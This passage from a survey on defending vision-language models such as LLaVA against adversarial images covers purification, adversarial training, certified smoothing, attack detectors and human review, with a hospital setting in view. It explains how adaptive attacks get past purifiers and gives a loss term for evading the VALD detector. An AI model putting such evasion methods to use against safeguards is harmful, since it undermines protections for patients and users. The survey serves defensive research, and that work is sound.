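A digital signature lets software check that nobody has changed a file since a particular device or organisation signed it. A scanner would compute a short fingerprint of the image and sign it with a secret key. Before passing the file to the model, the hospital's software would recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature. Changing one pixel by one level changes the fingerprint, so the check detects invisible perturbations as reliably as visible ones. It doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on clean images. The DICOM standard already supports signatures.

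An attacker can get past the check only by stealing the key, altering the image before it is signed or altering it after the check. In the hospital break-in by Mirsky and colleagues, signing the scans inside the CT scanner would have exposed the tampering, but signing them later on the server would have certified the altered scans as genuine. Rescaling and compression also change the fingerprint, so the check has to come before them.

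A signature can show where an image file came from and that it is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. Signatures therefore don't help when the attacker is the legitimate source of the image, such as a seller who uploads a product photo, or when a camera photographs a printed adversarial patch.

### Compression, noise and purification

Other defences are designed to destroy the perturbation. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where much of a perturbation often lies. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) found that compression raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on general questions from 45% to 68% under PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255.

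Adding random noise can work too. Malik and colleagues found that noise moved the encoder's output for an attacked image back towards its output for the clean one, raising the cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. A standard LLaVA's accuracy recovered from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The recovery held when the attacker averaged over the noise using expectation over transformation (EOT), but they say it doesn't extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

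Purification goes further and rebuilds the image. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, present a version called DiffCAP. It first mixes the attacked image with random noise n:

xₜ = √a · x_adv + √(1 − a) · n

The value of a starts at 1 and falls slightly at each step, so the noise increasingly masks the perturbation. After every step, an encoder computes a vector for the noisy image. Once two successive vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, the program stops adding noise and the diffusion model cleans the image. Easy images need fewer steps than hard ones, whereas the older DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image.

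The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on general questions (VQAv2) and questions about text in photographs (TextVQA), with and without an attack at 4/255.

| Defence | General, clean | General, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE encoder | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| Trainable JPEG compression | 68.8% | 45.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% |
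| DiffPure | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP removes nearly all of the attack's effect, but it lowers accuracy on questions about text by about a quarter, because purification smooths or redraws fine detail. Purification could do the same to a small nodule in a scan, though Fu and colleagues tested only everyday pictures.

The comparison also favours purification because the attacker had the model's gradients but didn't know about the purifier. A FARE encoder is part of the model, so those gradients would already reflect it.

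Fu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks at 8/255, using an approximate gradient for the purifier and EOT to handle its randomness. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's accuracy on general questions was 67.5% under the non-adaptive attack, 65.4% with the approximate gradient and 66.9% with EOT added. The adaptive attacks lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points more than the non-adaptive one, which is the warning sign described above.

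Another reason for doubt is that Fu and colleagues probably used a weaker attack for the adaptive tests than for the main experiment. The undefended model's accuracy was 23% to 27% in the adaptive tests, but 2.9% in the main experiment, where the attack had only a quarter of the budget. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between two attacks on the same benchmark at 8/255. A single run reduced accuracy to 26.3%, and a multi-stage attack reduced it to zero.

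Purifiers for image classifiers have failed against stronger adaptive attacks. *TARO* (2026) reports that with two standard purifiers, including a version of DiffPure, an attack called DiffBreak reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. DiffBreak makes smooth changes that resemble natural image content, so a denoiser tends to leave them in place. The attack doesn't have to stay within the usual limit on pixel changes, so this result isn't directly comparable with those above.

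*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes other successful attacks that compute gradients through the whole denoising process. According to this survey, nobody had yet published an adaptive attack that broke *CoDefend* (2025), which combines purification with an optimised prompt for VLMs, but this is weak evidence of security if few people have tried.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

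Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. For an encoder or a whole model with weights θ, it solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δⱼ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where L is the error on the correct output y. In the inner problem, PGD looks for the most harmful perturbation of each training image. In the outer problem, the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that altered image. The weights then change, so PGD has to find new perturbations. With three PGD steps per image, each update takes about four forward and backward passes instead of one.

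TeCoA, an early method for CLIP, used the class labels of the ImageNet photo collection as the correct output. The result worked for classification but less well for captions and questions. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which needs no labels. It keeps the new encoder's output for the altered image close to the original encoder's output for the clean one:

L = ‖g_new(x + δ) − g_original(x)‖²

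Because the vectors stay similar, developers can put the FARE encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

Some successors add text to this objective. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions instead of labels to guide the perturbations. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep FARE's term and add a second one, which brings the altered image closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption. They report better results than FARE on classification, captions and questions at 2/255. In one example, LLaVA called a Ferris wheel a bus when it used FARE, but answered correctly with the new encoder. However, they seem to have made the example images by attacking the undefended LLaVA, which is an easier test than attacking the new encoder.

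Malik and colleagues argue that FARE's compatibility with the original CLIP limits how robust it can become. They instead built LLaVA around AdvXLCLIP-L, which doesn't have to match CLIP's original output. It beat FARE in their captioning tests. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
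| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, projector and decoder also trained on attacked images | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The best version loses 5 percentage points on clean images and keeps about 60% of its clean accuracy under the stronger attack. These figures look worse than DiffCAP's, but they are more trustworthy because the attacker had all the weights and the defence had no hidden or random step to work around. The attack's perturbations were also twice as large as those used in training.

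In a targeted test with 25 photographs and three target captions, attacks on the standard model almost always succeeded. At 8/255, most attacks also succeeded against FARE, but the two versions with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted most of them.

The training also requires developers to retrain the projector and decoder around the new encoder, and Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, notes that protection may not extend to every kind of attack. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with natural variation, which used images that nobody had optimised against a model. A hospital that often receives unusual scans but rarely faces attackers could therefore lose more than it gains from the training.

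CLIP also has a text encoder. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained it on altered text, which improved image search and image generation under attack. This training doesn't protect the questions users put to LLaVA, because LLaVA uses only CLIP's vision encoder.

### What a certificate covers

The defences so far offer no guarantee, because a better attack may always appear. Randomized smoothing does offer a guarantee for a classifier. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on them all, and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the answers.

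Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can change them. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gives the winning answer, then after any perturbation δ that share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. The answer can't change while this share is above one half, which is the case for every δ shorter than

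R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ is 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, and the model answers "Yes" for 90% of the noisy copies of an X-ray. Then R = 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32. If a perturbation of length 0.2 were added to the X-ray, the model would still answer "Yes" for at least 68% of the noisy copies.

This is tiny compared with an ordinary attack. A change of 8/255 in all 338,688 values of a 336 × 336 colour image has a length of

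√338,688 × 8/255 ≈ 18.3

which is 57 times the certified radius. The certificate covers a change of 82 levels to a single value, but only a seventh of a level if every value changes. To cover the full 8/255 with 99.9% of the votes, σ would have to be about 5.9, nearly six times the whole range from black to white, and no picture would remain. The perturbation may still fail, but there is no proof that it will.

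Adding more noise extends the certified radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. They used more noise for the larger radius, which lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

*PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, adapted the method to medical versions of CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions. These models do badly on noisy images, and retraining them takes a lot of medical data. *PromptSmooth* instead replaced the words around each class name with adjustable vectors, trained only these on 16 noisy images per class, and adjusted them further for each new image. Certification used 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

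On images of nine types of colon tissue, they certified the correct answer for 74.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 1.5, they certified 45.6%. For these 224 × 224 images, a radius of 1.5 covers a change of about one level in every colour value.

The results on chest X-rays are much less useful. At a radius of 0.75, PromptSmooth certified 52.6% of answers in a two-way COVID test and 32.0% in a three-way pneumonia test. Ordinary accuracy was only 53.0% and 34.6%, about the same as guessing. A classifier that always gives the same answer is stable, so a certificate is useful only if the classifier is also accurate.

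The guarantee applies to a choice among a few classes, so it doesn't directly cover a written report. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to VLMs by sorting each answer into a class, such as a robot command or "harmful". The guarantee then depends on a bound on the sorter's error rate. This could certify the "Yes" to a question about an effusion, but not the details of the sentence that follows.

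### Detecting an attack

A detector only has to flag that something is wrong, not restore the right answer. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses the fact that perturbations are more fragile than real image content. It makes ten cropped, masked, blurred or compressed copies of an image and compares the encoder's output for each with its output for the original. If the outputs are similar enough, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model also describes the copies, and a second check compares the descriptions. If the descriptions disagree, a language model combines them, keeping what most of them mention.

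In tests with three models and three attacks, VALD detected 91% to 99.9% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. Most clean images took 1.9 seconds to process with VALD, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence, while suspicious images took up to 22.9 seconds.

Even this low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and 5% of clean images set off the alarm, there will be about 50 false alarms for each real one. In VALD, a false alarm usually only causes a delay while the software writes a new description. If a system sends every alarm to a doctor, though, the doctor might soon stop taking them seriously.

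One of the attacks, M-Attack, uses random crops while optimising the image, so its perturbations survive cropping. With cropped copies alone, VALD's captions were as poor as those of the undefended LLaVA (0.359 and 0.360 on a similarity score). With all four kinds of copy, the score recovered to 0.673, close to the 0.722 for clean images. But an attacker who knows about the full mixture could optimise the image to survive all of it:

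J′ = J + λ · average of cos(g(x + δ), g(T(x + δ))) over transformations T

The second term makes the altered image and its copies look alike to the encoder. None of the three attacks included such a term.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures where an image lies relative to many text descriptions in CLIP's space and compares this profile with those of clean images. An attacker with CLIP's weights could also try to imitate a clean image's profile.

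### Is the encoder the wrong place for a defence?

Arokiaraj and colleagues studied the decoder and concluded that defences acting on the pixels or the encoder probably won't be enough, because the decoder determines which corrupted images produce a wrong answer. They propose placing a detector between the projector and the decoder, where their simple classifier separated susceptible images from resistant ones.

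That classifier predicted which attacks would succeed, since both groups consisted of attacked images. It is not yet an attack detector, which would also need to distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

The results with robust encoders are also strong evidence against the conclusion. Replacing the standard encoder with AdvXLCLIP-L and training LLaVA in the usual way raised accuracy under the stronger attack from zero to 25.9%. Even if the decoder determines which corrupted images lead to errors, an encoder that prevents the corruption reduces the number of errors. The decoder may help explain why some attacks still succeed. Training it on attacked images added another 4.3 percentage points, but only once the encoder was robust.

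### Asking the question differently

PDA, a method from Xu and colleagues, varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model writes five paraphrases and breaks each into three simpler questions, such as whether a garment covers the upper body. The VLM answers all fifteen. The language model combines the three answers for each paraphrase, and a vote among the five results decides the final answer. This needs no access to the VLM's weights but raises the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds.

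Under attack at 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on general questions from 44.5% to 75.4%, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Adding random changes to the image raised accuracy under attack to 80%. PDA kept accuracy at 70% to 74% against attackers who averaged over its paraphrases, its simpler questions or both.

However, the attacks were weak. The undefended model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 2.9% in tests by Fu and colleagues using the same model, benchmark and budget. The attack that averaged over both sources of randomness should have been the strongest, but it did less damage than either of the others. Rephrasing the question doesn't make an attack on the encoder's features any harder, because that attack doesn't use the question.

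PDA also raised GPT-5's accuracy on general questions from 81% to 90% when it was tested with adversarial images made using LLaVA. Xu and colleagues don't give GPT-5's accuracy on the unaltered images, so PDA may have improved its answers generally rather than countered the attack. On ImageNet-D, a set of AI-generated pictures, PDA improved LLaVA's accuracy by 13 percentage points even without an attack. Warning the model that the image may be adversarial did little against hidden text, and it brought only marginal gains for a standard LLaVA under the stronger attack of Malik and colleagues.

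### After the answer

Checking the answer with a second model offers limited protection, because the same image often misleads both models. O-Attack succeeded in 77% of cases on average across commercial models. Even if two such models failed independently, the attack would mislead both in 59% of cases and push both towards the same false scene. Independent failures are unlikely, because transfer attacks exploit what different encoders have in common.

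A second source of data gives better protection if the attacker can't alter it. An ultrasound scan can confirm or rule out fluid around the lung even if someone has tampered with the X-ray. The system has to interpret the two sources separately before comparing them, as with a car's camera and LiDAR.

Human review works on the same principle. Perturbations designed for an encoder usually don't change how a person reads the image, so a doctor who reads the scan before seeing the model's answer provides an independent check. A doctor who reads only the report, or searches the scan for the finding it describes, is much less independent. Reading every scan first would take most of the time the model saves, so a hospital might reserve it for emergencies and for answers that would change the treatment.

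Regulators have begun to address adversarial inputs. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to take appropriate measures against inputs designed to make a model err. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that lists such inputs among the cybersecurity threats manufacturers should consider. Neither document specifies how large a perturbation a model must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack.
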